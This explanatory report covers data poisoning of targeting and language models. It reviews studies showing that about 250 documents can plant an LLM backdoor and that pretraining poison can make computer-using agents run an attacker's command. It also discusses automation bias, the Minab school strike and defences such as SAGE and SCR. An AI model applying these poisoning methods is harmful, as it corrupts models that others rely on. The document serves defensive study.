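Coordination has to be fairly exact. In a similar résumé experiment, Karan and colleagues had some members use the wrong character or put it in the wrong place. With enough of these mistakes, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one twice as large with a 40% error rate. A single intelligence service that edits files by computer would have little trouble being this consistent, but one that relied on hundreds of soldiers to paint the same mark on vehicles probably would struggle.

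If no ordinary example contains the signal, ξ is 0 and, under the theorem, any group succeeds completely, even if it supplies only one example in a million. This odd result follows because the theorem describes a learner that knows the exact mixture of data. A real network has to learn the signal from a limited number of examples, and experiments are needed to determine how many.

### The study of 250 documents

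In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest such experiment up to that time, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers usually do, but kept the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

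The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes), or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Extra clean text probably has little effect because it lacks the trigger, like the clean pictures in the earlier truck example. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. If this holds more widely, collecting more data won't protect a model, and it gives attackers more places to plant documents.

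Anthropic's summary limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Further training on clean text gradually weakened one backdoor. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a raw language model into a usable product.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the initial training text of three models, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that operates a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and an ordinary-looking trigger, the backdoor survived the clean training and worked in 13% of test cases on the smallest model, 52% on the middle one and 93% on the largest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it worked in only 10.5% of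 cases on the largest model. Tests without a trigger did not reveal the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues counted a case as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, so these percentages are higher than they would be for a single attempt. The attack also needed far more text, since a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as many as in the 250 documents. At 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the success rate was still above zero. Teaching a model a complicated action that survives later training therefore seems to take many more examples than teaching it to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same amount of text, so their results don't show whether the number of examples needed stays constant as the training data grows.

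An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated false comments on web pages and tracked them through developers' filters. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 72% of the comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Together, these rates give any page about a 0.13% chance of carrying a false comment into the final dataset, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages there would have to try roughly 190,000.

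Graf and colleagues also planted a preference for one company over another that needed no trigger. Larger models kept less of this preference after clean fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept under 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, possibly because ordinary text can contradict a general preference but seldom contradicts a rule tied to a trigger. The models also differed in size and training, so it is too early to say that larger models are always more vulnerable.

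The poisoned share of the training data still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that the damage to a language model's performance on clean text grows roughly as a power of that share.

### Why detectors may be different

Planting a backdoor in a targeting model may take more than 250 poisoned pictures. A painted mark looks different as distance, angle and light change, whereas a phrase in a text is always the same sequence of tokens, so a detector may need many more examples to learn the mark. The detector must also learn to locate the object and ignore irrelevant parts of the scene. In the TNO experiment with military vehicles, even poisoning 20% of the pictures had little effect.

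Other image experiments found that attacks failed at very low poisoning rates. In *CIS-BA*, the success rate against a YOLOv3 detector rose with the poisoning rate and levelled off above about 0.9%. For models that answer questions about pictures, *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that three kinds of backdoor failed completely at 0.1%. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that some image triggers worked poorly at 1% and well at about 5%.

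None of these results shows whether poisoning a detector depends on the number of poisoned pictures or on their share of the training data. To find out, researchers would have to hold the number of poisoned pictures fixed while adding clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did with text. The 250-document result is more directly relevant to the language models that summarise reports and rank targets inside a decision-support system, though nobody has shown that so few documents could change such a ranking.

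### When a model's mistakes return as labels

A model can also produce false agreement without an attacker, when developers retrain it on detections that analysts have wrongly confirmed. Its old mistakes then look like new observations. *Performative Prediction* (2023) surveys the wider problem of predictions that change the data later used to train the model.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a flexible model, that poisoned labels have led the model to give one type of civilian flatbed a 17% chance of being military, and that the system draws a box around everything above 15%. Analysts reject 80% of these boxes and wrongly confirm the other 20%. Developers then train the next model only on the analysts' decisions. A fifth of the flatbeds are now labeled "military", so the new model gives each of them a 20% chance, and the system draws boxes around them all again.

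The attacker's examples are no longer in the training set, but the error is slightly larger than before and returns in every round. If the analysts had rejected 90% of the boxes, the next model would have given the flatbeds a 10% chance, the system would have stopped displaying them, and the loop would have ended. In this simple model, the error survives whenever analysts confirm a share of the false boxes that is above the display threshold, so a low threshold makes such loops more likely.

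Missed targets can re-enter the training data in the same way, since a launcher without a box may count as background in the next round. This error is even less likely to be caught, because analysts would have to search images without boxes to find it, and they have little reason to do that when the system is meant to save them from searching.

A model that stops changing after repeated retraining can still be wrong. In the flatbed example, the model settles on a 20% chance that these flatbeds are military. If the developers also test it on pictures labeled according to the analysts' decisions, it will look perfectly calibrated, because 20% of these flatbeds are labeled military.

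## From a wrong classification to a wrong strike

A wrong classification causes harm only when people act on it. Armed forces normally take four steps to get from a classification to a strike. Someone nominates the object as a target, analysts review the evidence, a commander approves the strike, and a crew or a missile carries it out. At each step, somebody could notice that a truck labelled as military is civilian. Poisoning makes this less likely, mainly because it sends more false targets through these steps.

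### How many alarms are false

In the earlier truck example, false labels lowered the model's threshold from 2 to 1.6. Suppose an army runs both versions of that model over 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. The unpoisoned version wrongly flags 2.3% of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, or about 225, and detects 98 of the military ones. The poisoned version wrongly flags 5.5%, or about 543, and detects 99.

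Bayes' rule gives the odds that a flagged vehicle really is military:

odds = (military vehicles / civilian vehicles) × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

Honest data: (100/9,900) × (97.7% / 2.28%) = 0.43, a chance of about 30%

Poisoned data: (100/9,900) × (99.2% / 5.48%) = 0.18, a chance of about 15%

The second factor is the likelihood ratio of an alarm, which poisoning cuts from 43 to 18. As in the earlier example of rare targets, most alarms are wrong even with the unpoisoned model. If military vehicles made up 10% of the traffic, as they might near a front line, 83% of the unpoisoned model's alarms would be right, and 67% of the poisoned model's. The mix of traffic matters more than the poisoning in this example, so a model that works well at the front can become dangerous in a quiet province even if no one has tampered with it.

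### Nomination

When a detection becomes a target nomination, it acquires coordinates, a priority and often a proposed weapon. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the Maven Smart System also generated plans with attack routes and munitions during the Iran campaign. This planning assumes the identification is correct, so a false positive can reach the next reviewer as part of a plan that looks complete. If the file contains only "military truck" and a grid reference, later reviewers cannot tell whether the model's score was 51% or 99%. Keeping the score, the original picture and its date attached to the nomination would at least let them question the identification.

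An army can also require a second sensor to confirm each alarm. Suppose a radar model wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles, recognises 90% of military ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the camera model. If both must agree, the 543 false alarms fall to about 27 and the 99 correct ones to 89, so 77% of the remaining alarms are right, but the army misses ten more real targets. But if both models learned from pictures that the same contractor had mislabelled, their mistakes would overlap and the second model might remove few of the false alarms.

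### Review

Analysts then review what the model has flagged. Under the table's assumptions, they reject 80% of the false alarms and keep every real target.

| Out of 10,000 vehicles | Honest data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 225 | 543 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 98 | 99 |
| Civilian vehicles left after review | 45 | 109 |
| Share of the reviewed list that is military | 68% | 48% |

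With the poisoned model, more than half the vehicles on the reviewed list are civilian. But this assumes that reviewers catch 80% of false alarms, and poisoning could change that rate.

Reviewers might catch more of the false alarms that poisoning adds, because it changes how the model classifies an image but not how a person sees it. Where a painted symbol sets off a backdoor, a person just sees a farm truck with a symbol on it. In the truck example, the 318 extra false alarms all have feature values between 1.6 and 2, which are more typical of civilian trucks than of military ones. A reviewer judging from the picture should find them easier to reject than the original 225. If reviewers rejected 90% of the extra alarms and 80% of the others, 77 civilian vehicles would get through instead of 109. This advantage disappears when the truck is only a few dozen pixels long and the reviewer can't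 see enough detail to tell that the model is wrong.

Poisoning the model leaves reviewers less time for each alarm. The clean model produces 323 alarms and the poisoned one 642, so one analyst with eight hours would have 89 seconds per alarm with the first and 45 with the second. If the hurry lowered the share of civilian vehicles that reviewers reject from 80% to 60%, 217 civilian vehicles would pass review as targets, nearly five times as many as with the clean model and unhurried reviewers.

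The reviewers may also defer to the model. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to overrate a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

### Experiments on trust in targeting advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) measured how readily people change their minds when a machine's answer differs from theirs. In each of 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission, volunteers saw eight greyscale pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say which symbol it had carried.

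A robot then gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as fallible, but its opinion was random, agreeing with the participant in half the rounds regardless of who was right. The participant answered again and decided whether to launch a missile. The researchers had reminded everyone beforehand that mistakes could kill children.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
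| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about the missile reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answers and became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications for a humanoid robot and 65.1% for a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box. The text box is closer to what an analyst sees.

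The figures from the first experiment imply that participants abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones, assuming they started out equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree. If analysts did the same, those who would have rejected 80% of false alarms on their own would reject only about 38%, and some 340 of the 543 civilian vehicles would pass review. The true number would probably be lower, because participants were less willing to change their minds when they had first seen civilians.

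The 41.3% accuracy in the second experiment is puzzling. Holbrook and colleagues found that people reversed wrong answers more readily than right ones in that experiment too, so with 67.3% of answers reversed, accuracy should have stayed above about 45%. The high reversal rate is the safer result to rely on.

The task was a memory test. Participants could not look at the symbol again, zoom in or ask for another sensor, and their confidence in their first answers averaged only about 55%. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble military procedure and call for studies with soldiers and other professionals. A trained analyst with a clear picture should be harder to sway.

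Real conditions could also be worse. The participants had to give an answer before they heard the robot's, whereas a drone analyst usually sees the model's box at the same time as the truck and may never form a separate opinion. Analysts would also have some reason to trust a poisoned model, because it is right about most vehicles. After watching it perform well for months, they would have no particular reason to doubt it about the few that an attacker chose. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, which reduced excessive trust in an earlier study on planning healthy meals. But their own participants gave an answer first and still reversed it most of the time when the robot contradicted them, so an initial answer alone may not be enough.

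Research on military decisions is more encouraging, but it concerns a different kind of advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, compared a robot adviser with a human one in ethical dilemmas. People in the robot group often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none described following the robot blindly. However, this evidence comes from what participants wrote about their choices, and people can be influenced without knowing it. One participant called the system "useful for intel" but did not much trust its advice. A targeting model supplies the kind of information this participant was willing to accept, so doubts about a machine's ethics may offer little protection when it misidentifies a truck.

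No public experiment appears to have measured how often working targeting analysts reject a poisoned model's false alarms. On the present evidence, a rejection rate of 80% is optimistic when objects are small and blurred and analysts are rushed, but it may be reasonable when images are clear and analysts have enough time.

### Approval

Under American doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike and must distinguish military objects from civilian ones, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*. Target vetting, which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, is optional. The commander's staff also estimate how many civilians an attack might harm. That estimate is a weak defence against misidentification because it counts the civilians near the target, which leaves out the driver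 of the grain truck if the file describes the truck as military.

A commander can't examine every entry on a long list. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2025 paper on drones that accompany fighter jets, warns that a pilot choosing quickly from an AI's list might not notice that one civilian aircraft has been wrongly tagged as a threat. The warning is based on general research on automation bias, and the paper doesn't test it, but arithmetic supports the concern.

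Suppose the staff pick ten targets at random from the reviewed list in the truck example and investigate each one thoroughly. With 48% of the list correct, the chance that all ten are genuine is less than one in a thousand, so the staff would almost certainly discover a problem. But if only one of 200 entries were false, ten checks would find it 5% of the time. Random checking takes little effort and can catch a model that has become generally unreliable, but it offers little protection against an attacker who wants a single wrong strike.

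### Attack

The last chance to catch a misidentification depends on the weapon. A drone crew can watch a truck for several minutes before firing, and may see it stop at a market or pick up a family. They can then break off if they know they are supposed to question the identification and have the authority to do so. A longer look may not help if they are watching the same blurred video that misled the model.

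A cruise missile often flies hundreds of kilometres to coordinates that planners have given it, with no crew aboard to notice a playground at the target. Unless someone is watching the site from elsewhere, any misidentification has to be caught before launch. The risk is especially high for buildings, because their coordinates may come from a database entry that is years old.

### The school at Minab

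On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to a preliminary inquiry, officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Officials could not yet explain why nobody had rechecked the data. A *Washington Post* report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also pointed to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

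Bloomberg published a longer investigation in September, based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it. The newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline goes further than its text, which describes AI as one of three contributing failures. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) gives the same main causes in a separate summary: old intelligence, satellite images that nobody had updated in time, and excessive trust in AI.

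By 2017, the school apparently had its own entrances and was walled off from the base. A 2018 satellite picture showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. A US government watchdog pointed out its deficiencies in 2020, and its automated replacement is years late.

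The later steps did not stop the error either. It is still unclear whether Central Command used the optional vetting process. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to reverify old intelligence. These warnings had appeared in the software used to develop targets. According to Erfan, the Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site.

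American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is one every 86 seconds on average, though many people worked in parallel, so each target could have received more time than that. Bloomberg found that Maven had helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected the system to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

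This expectation is a form of automation bias that the experiments with robots didn't test. The staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked, and may not have read any particular answer from Maven as proof that the site was military. The absence of a warning is evidence only if the system would have flagged a real problem.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The company has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The change suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, since a company can add a safeguard it never promised.

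CNN's sources said people ignored warnings, while Bloomberg's said the system gave none. Both accounts could be true if the warnings came from other software, or if they concerned the age of files in general rather than the school specifically. The difference matters for any remedy, because adding more warnings may achieve little if officers overrode one.

### AI or people?

Much of the public argument has been about whether to blame the machine or its users. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. It also quotes retired general David Petraeus, who said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely done what their programmers intended, and that their users may have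 been unable to keep up. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. If the database listed the site as military and Maven recommended it on that basis, the software may have worked as designed and still helped to kill the children. A person's sign-off doesn't show that they had the time or information to find the error. Nothing published so far suggests that an image-recognition model classified the playground as a barracks. On the available evidence, the original fault was an old record that people failed to correct or check, and the software helped them act on it faster.

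No one has reported evidence that an enemy planted the record, which had once been accurate. Minab is therefore a case of outdated data, and it can't show how easily an attacker could get a false entry into the database or how a poisoned model would behave. It does show that a false entry can pass through the entire chain in a well-funded military, even when another of that military's systems already contains the correction. A forged record might have been more likely to be caught, because a new entry could raise questions that a familiar one no longer did.

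Some targeting experts quoted by the *Los Angeles Times* want an automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, which could have flagged the school for a person to examine. An enemy could exploit that too by marking a barracks as a school on a public map. Since a flag would only prompt a human review, the false label would normally delay or prevent a strike on the barracks rather than kill civilians.

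Counts of the dead vary. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that at least 165 civilians had died, while Iranian officials said at least 175 people had. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the total at about 180. Bloomberg's September investigation counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and a UN mission later reported 157. The *Los Angeles Times* estimate of 120 covers only children, so it doesn't contradict the higher totals.

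The Pentagon has been slow to publish its findings. It opened a formal investigation in March, and in May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end". In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported, citing CNN, that an intelligence review connected with the strike had been delayed. An Associated Press reconstruction, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also carried that month, quoted an official as saying the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes pressure from Congress.

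By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In mid-October the progressive news site Common Dreams reported, in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), that the Pentagon intended to withhold it until after the midterm elections. It was still unpublished on 23 October, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has released it since the elections on 3 November. Until it does, accounts of Maven's part in the strike rest largely on unnamed officials and on a company with an obvious interest in how that part is judged.

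### Friendly forces: the Patriot and the Tornado

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry investigated the accident, and Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary in 2004.

The board found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. To cover the many such missiles in use worldwide, engineers had written classification criteria so broad that the returning jet also met them.

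The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic query to the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, but received no reply. The transponder had probably failed. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of other traffic in the area. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and had paid little attention to false alarms. They fired under the rules for self-defence. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

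A working transponder, contact with someone who knew the jet was due, or a short delay could have prevented the deaths. As at Minab, the operators treated missing information as evidence. A missing reply is strong evidence of an enemy only if friendly transponders hardly ever fail, and in this war they were unreliable.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record and argued that even a very rare failure was likely to happen somewhere. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in airspace covered by some 60 Patriot units, which meant millions of possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft. On 2 April 2003, a Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft, an American Navy jet, killing its pilot. The task force also noted that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators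 to trust the software.

The loss of the Tornado shows that trained people with the authority to refuse can approve a computer's false classification when they have a minute to decide and believe they are under attack. A poisoned air-defence model would put its operators in the same position. The Tornado case involved neither a learned model nor an attacker, so it is not evidence of how often poisoning would succeed. No friendly-fire case from 2026 appears to have an official finding that false or outdated data caused it.

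The 2003 investigators could read the Patriot's classification criteria and see that they were too broad. Investigators of a poisoned model would have no written criteria to check, because a neural network doesn't contain any.

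## Finding and limiting poisoned data

The model has no written criteria to inspect, so defenders have to look for poison in the training data, in the model's behaviour, or in conflicts between its output and other evidence. Poison is easiest to remove before training, when defenders can simply delete a false picture. Once a model has learned from the picture, they may have to retrain the model.

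### Records and second opinions

A good provenance record tracks a picture from the camera to the training set. It lists the sensor, time and place, the people who labelled the picture and approved the label, and the programs that cropped or resized it. At each step, whoever handles the file computes a hash and signs it with a private key, and the next recipient checks the signature. If an outsider swaps the picture, the check fails. But these checks don't detect decoys. A drone picture of an inflatable launcher would have valid signatures at every step, because the camera did record that scene.

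Records are especially useful after someone discovers a problem. Suppose an army learns that one of its annotators worked for a foreign intelligence service. If each label carries its annotator's name, the developers can remove that person's labels and retrain the model. Without the names, they would have to distrust the whole dataset.

Developers can also have a second annotator label pictures without seeing the first label. Relabelling everything is expensive, so they will probably check a sample. In the earlier example, 200 decoys were hidden among 1,000 pictures labelled "launcher" in a dataset of a million. Twenty pictures drawn at random from the whole dataset have a 0.4% chance of including at least one decoy, but twenty drawn from those labelled "launcher" have a 98.8% chance. The check works only if the second annotator can recognise a decoy. Sampling only pictures labelled "launcher"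 also misses real launchers labelled as lorries, which are mixed in with a much larger number of lorry pictures. If 0.5% of all labels were false, developers would need to check about 600 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one false label.

People are bad at spotting clean-label poisoning, in which the pictures are altered but their labels are correct. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks. They missed more than 86% of the altered clean-label pictures, close to the result expected from guessing. Researchers have therefore written programs to screen for them.

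### How AutoDetect finds a patch

Liezenga and colleagues designed AutoDetect to find visible patches in a training set. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and then tries to rebuild the picture from that code. The method has five steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on ordinary photographs until it rebuilds them well. It becomes good at common textures such as grass and sky, but gets little practice with garish printed squares.
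2. Run a small set of hand-checked pictures through it and measure the error at each pixel. Average the errors over every square of 25 by 25 pixels.
3. Fit a bell curve to these averages, to show how large the error in a square normally is.
4. Calculate the same averages for each picture under inspection and keep only the largest.
5. Flag the picture if that largest error lies above a chosen percentile of the bell curve.

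AutoDetect keeps the largest error because a 25-by-25-pixel patch covers only 0.6% of a 320-by-320-pixel picture and would hardly change an average over the whole picture.

On TNO's military pictures, AutoDetect scored 0.941. The score is the chance that the program rates a random picture with a patch as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. PAD, a method for locating patches, scored 0.902, and PaDiM, which comes from the inspection of factory products, scored 0.538. The gap between AutoDetect and PAD was much larger on the everyday pictures in COCO, where AutoDetect scored 0.965 and PAD scored 0.633. PAD has the advantage of needing no clean pictures, but it was so slow that the researchers tested it on only a tenth of the COCO pictures.

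AutoDetect needs little trusted data. Its autoencoder was trained only on COCO, and training it on military pictures instead did not help. The bell curve for the military dataset was based on just 99 pictures, which one person could check in a day.

The score doesn't show how many false alarms a user would get. Half the test pictures contained a patch, a far higher share than in most realistic attacks. If a threshold catches 90% of patches and flags 10% of clean pictures, then in a set of 5,000 pictures with 50 poisoned ones, the program would flag 45 poisoned pictures and 495 clean ones. This would still be useful, because a person can look through 540 pictures and will usually recognise a printed square. The developer would have to test the threshold on clean pictures first, because a picture contains nearly 88,000 overlapping squares, and the largest of that many errors will be well above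 average even in a clean picture.

AutoDetect is poor at finding small patches. With its usual settings, it scored about 0.50 on COCO for patches 10 pixels wide and 0.53 for patches 15 pixels wide, which is close to guessing. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can do much harm, although a 10-pixel patch gave the best result in one of their own tests. The pattern also affected detection, with a chessboard the easiest of three patches to find and a picture of a banana with a white border the hardest.

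AutoDetect suits visible patches because it looks for a small area unlike anything in ordinary photographs. An image of a civilian truck labelled "military truck" contains no such area. A faint change in brightness across a whole satellite image adds only a little reconstruction error everywhere, and a basketball or a mug is an ordinary object that the autoencoder may rebuild quite well. Liezenga and colleagues don't expect AutoDetect to work against poisoning without patches. They inserted all their patches digitally, so it is unclear how well AutoDetect would find a painted panel that a drone had filmed in rain. They also didn't train a detector on the cleaned data to check whether the attack still worked.

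### Screening with a few trusted examples

SAGE is a method for finding alterations too slight to see. It compares each training picture with a few that an expert has already checked. In the main tests, Han and colleagues gave it 20 pictures known to be clean, two from each of ten classes, and two known to be poisoned. A network that had learned from a separate dataset measured the similarity s between each unchecked picture and the 22 checked ones. SAGE then calculated

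suspicion = (sum of e^(τs) over the confirmed poisons) / (sum of e^(τs) over all checked pictures)

SAGE removes a picture if its suspicion is at least 0.5. The number τ, which the network learns, controls how much more weight SAGE gives to the most similar pictures. For example, a picture might have a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean pictures. If τ is 13, each poison counts about 49 times as much as each clean picture, and the suspicion is 0.83, so SAGE removes the picture.

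Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 with 500 of its 50,000 training pictures poisoned. The attacks needed no trigger and aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. One attack, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded in every trial without a defence when its alterations were faintest. SAGE found all 500 poisoned pictures and reduced the success rate to zero. The model's accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

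The next table gives the results for another attack, gradient matching, at medium strength. Deep k-NN removes pictures whose labels differ from those of similar pictures. Meta-Sift ranks pictures by how likely they are to be clean, and EPIC drops pictures that are isolated from the rest during training.

| Defence | Poisoned pictures removed, out of 500 | All pictures removed | Attack success rate |
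|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% |

SAGE was by far the best at finding the poison, but the last column is hard to interpret. Deep k-NN removed only 39 of the 500 poisoned pictures, yet the attack almost stopped working. The undefended model was also about five points more accurate than the defended ones, and losing 225 of 50,000 pictures can't explain that gap. The researchers may have trained the undefended model differently, which may account for part of the drop in attack success. The Bullseye Polytope result is better evidence because accuracy hardly changed there.

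SAGE was less effective against backdoors. Four clean-label backdoor attacks succeeded in 90% to 94% of cases without a defence and in 13% to 46% with SAGE. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only about half the poisoned pictures in a triggerless attack, although the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%.

SAGE also needs two confirmed poisons, so the defender must already know that an attack has taken place. An army might get such examples from a captured document or an arrested annotator. SAGE can then find the other poisoned pictures only if they resemble these examples. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the poisons more varied but somewhat less effective, and they didn't test this. They also warn that SAGE may work less well on pictures unlike everyday photographs, which would include radar images.

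*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires no confirmed poisons but more clean pictures. The method first trains a classifier on the suspect data, even though the classifier may learn the backdoor. The classifier represents each picture internally as a long list of numbers, which SCR tries to reproduce by mixing the lists of 30 clean pictures from the same class. It then subtracts the mixture from the original list, leaving the part that the clean pictures can't reproduce.

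A picture of a truck in unusual light will also leave a remainder, so a large remainder is not enough to show poisoning. But pictures with the same trigger tend to have remainders that point in the same direction. SCR looks for a class in which this shared direction is much stronger than in the others, then removes the pictures in that class whose remainders lie furthest in that direction. When Yang and colleagues skipped the comparison between classes, the method flagged 47% to 63% of clean pictures, compared with less than 2% for the full version.

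The full version found an average of over 99.5% of the poisoned pictures in each of three datasets, across up to twelve backdoor attacks. After the researchers removed the flagged pictures and retrained the model, the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. When they ran SCR on unpoisoned data, it removed nothing.

A small false-alarm rate can still remove a large share of one class. In one CIFAR-10 test, SCR found 491 of the 500 poisoned pictures, which made up 1% of the data. Going by the published rates, it also removed about 500 clean pictures, all from classes it had marked as suspicious. That normally means a single class of about 5,000 pictures. Losing a tenth of its clean pictures of cars would matter little to an army, but losing a tenth of those of a rare launcher could matter more, because it may have very few.

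SCR assumes that the attacker has chosen a single class as the false answer. It also needs enough classes to judge what is normal, which could be a problem for a dataset like TNO's, which has only three. It needs thirty clean pictures per class, which is reasonable for ten classes but adds up to 6,000 pictures for 200. These pictures also have to be truly clean. In an earlier study cited by Han and colleagues, a single poisoned picture among 100 supposedly clean ones made another detection method perform worse than guessing.

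Neither SAGE nor SCR has public results on military pictures or object detectors. Their results on everyday pictures are promising, particularly SCR's, but a method that works on a small picture of one car may not work on a drone picture with twelve vehicles in it.

### Voting among separately trained models

Developers can limit the effect of poisoned data without finding it. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2021) split the training data into separate parts, trained one model on each part and combined the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to exactly one part, so one added example can influence only one model.

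Suppose 51 models judge a truck, and 39 say "civilian" and 12 say "military". Each vote that changes sides reduces the lead of 27 by two. After 13 changes the result is still 26 to 25, so no 13 poisoned examples added to the data could have changed the answer. With 14, the attacker might win. In general, when there are two possible answers, the number of added examples that the vote can tolerate is

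(votes for the winner − votes for the loser − 1) / 2, rounded down

The guarantee holds for any kind of poisoning, including kinds that nobody has invented yet. It is weaker if the attacker can replace existing examples, because a replacement may remove a clean example from one part and add a poisoned one to another. Each replacement could then change two votes, so the result in the example would be guaranteed against only six replacements. The guarantee also doesn't make the answer correct, since all 39 models may be wrong about the truck.

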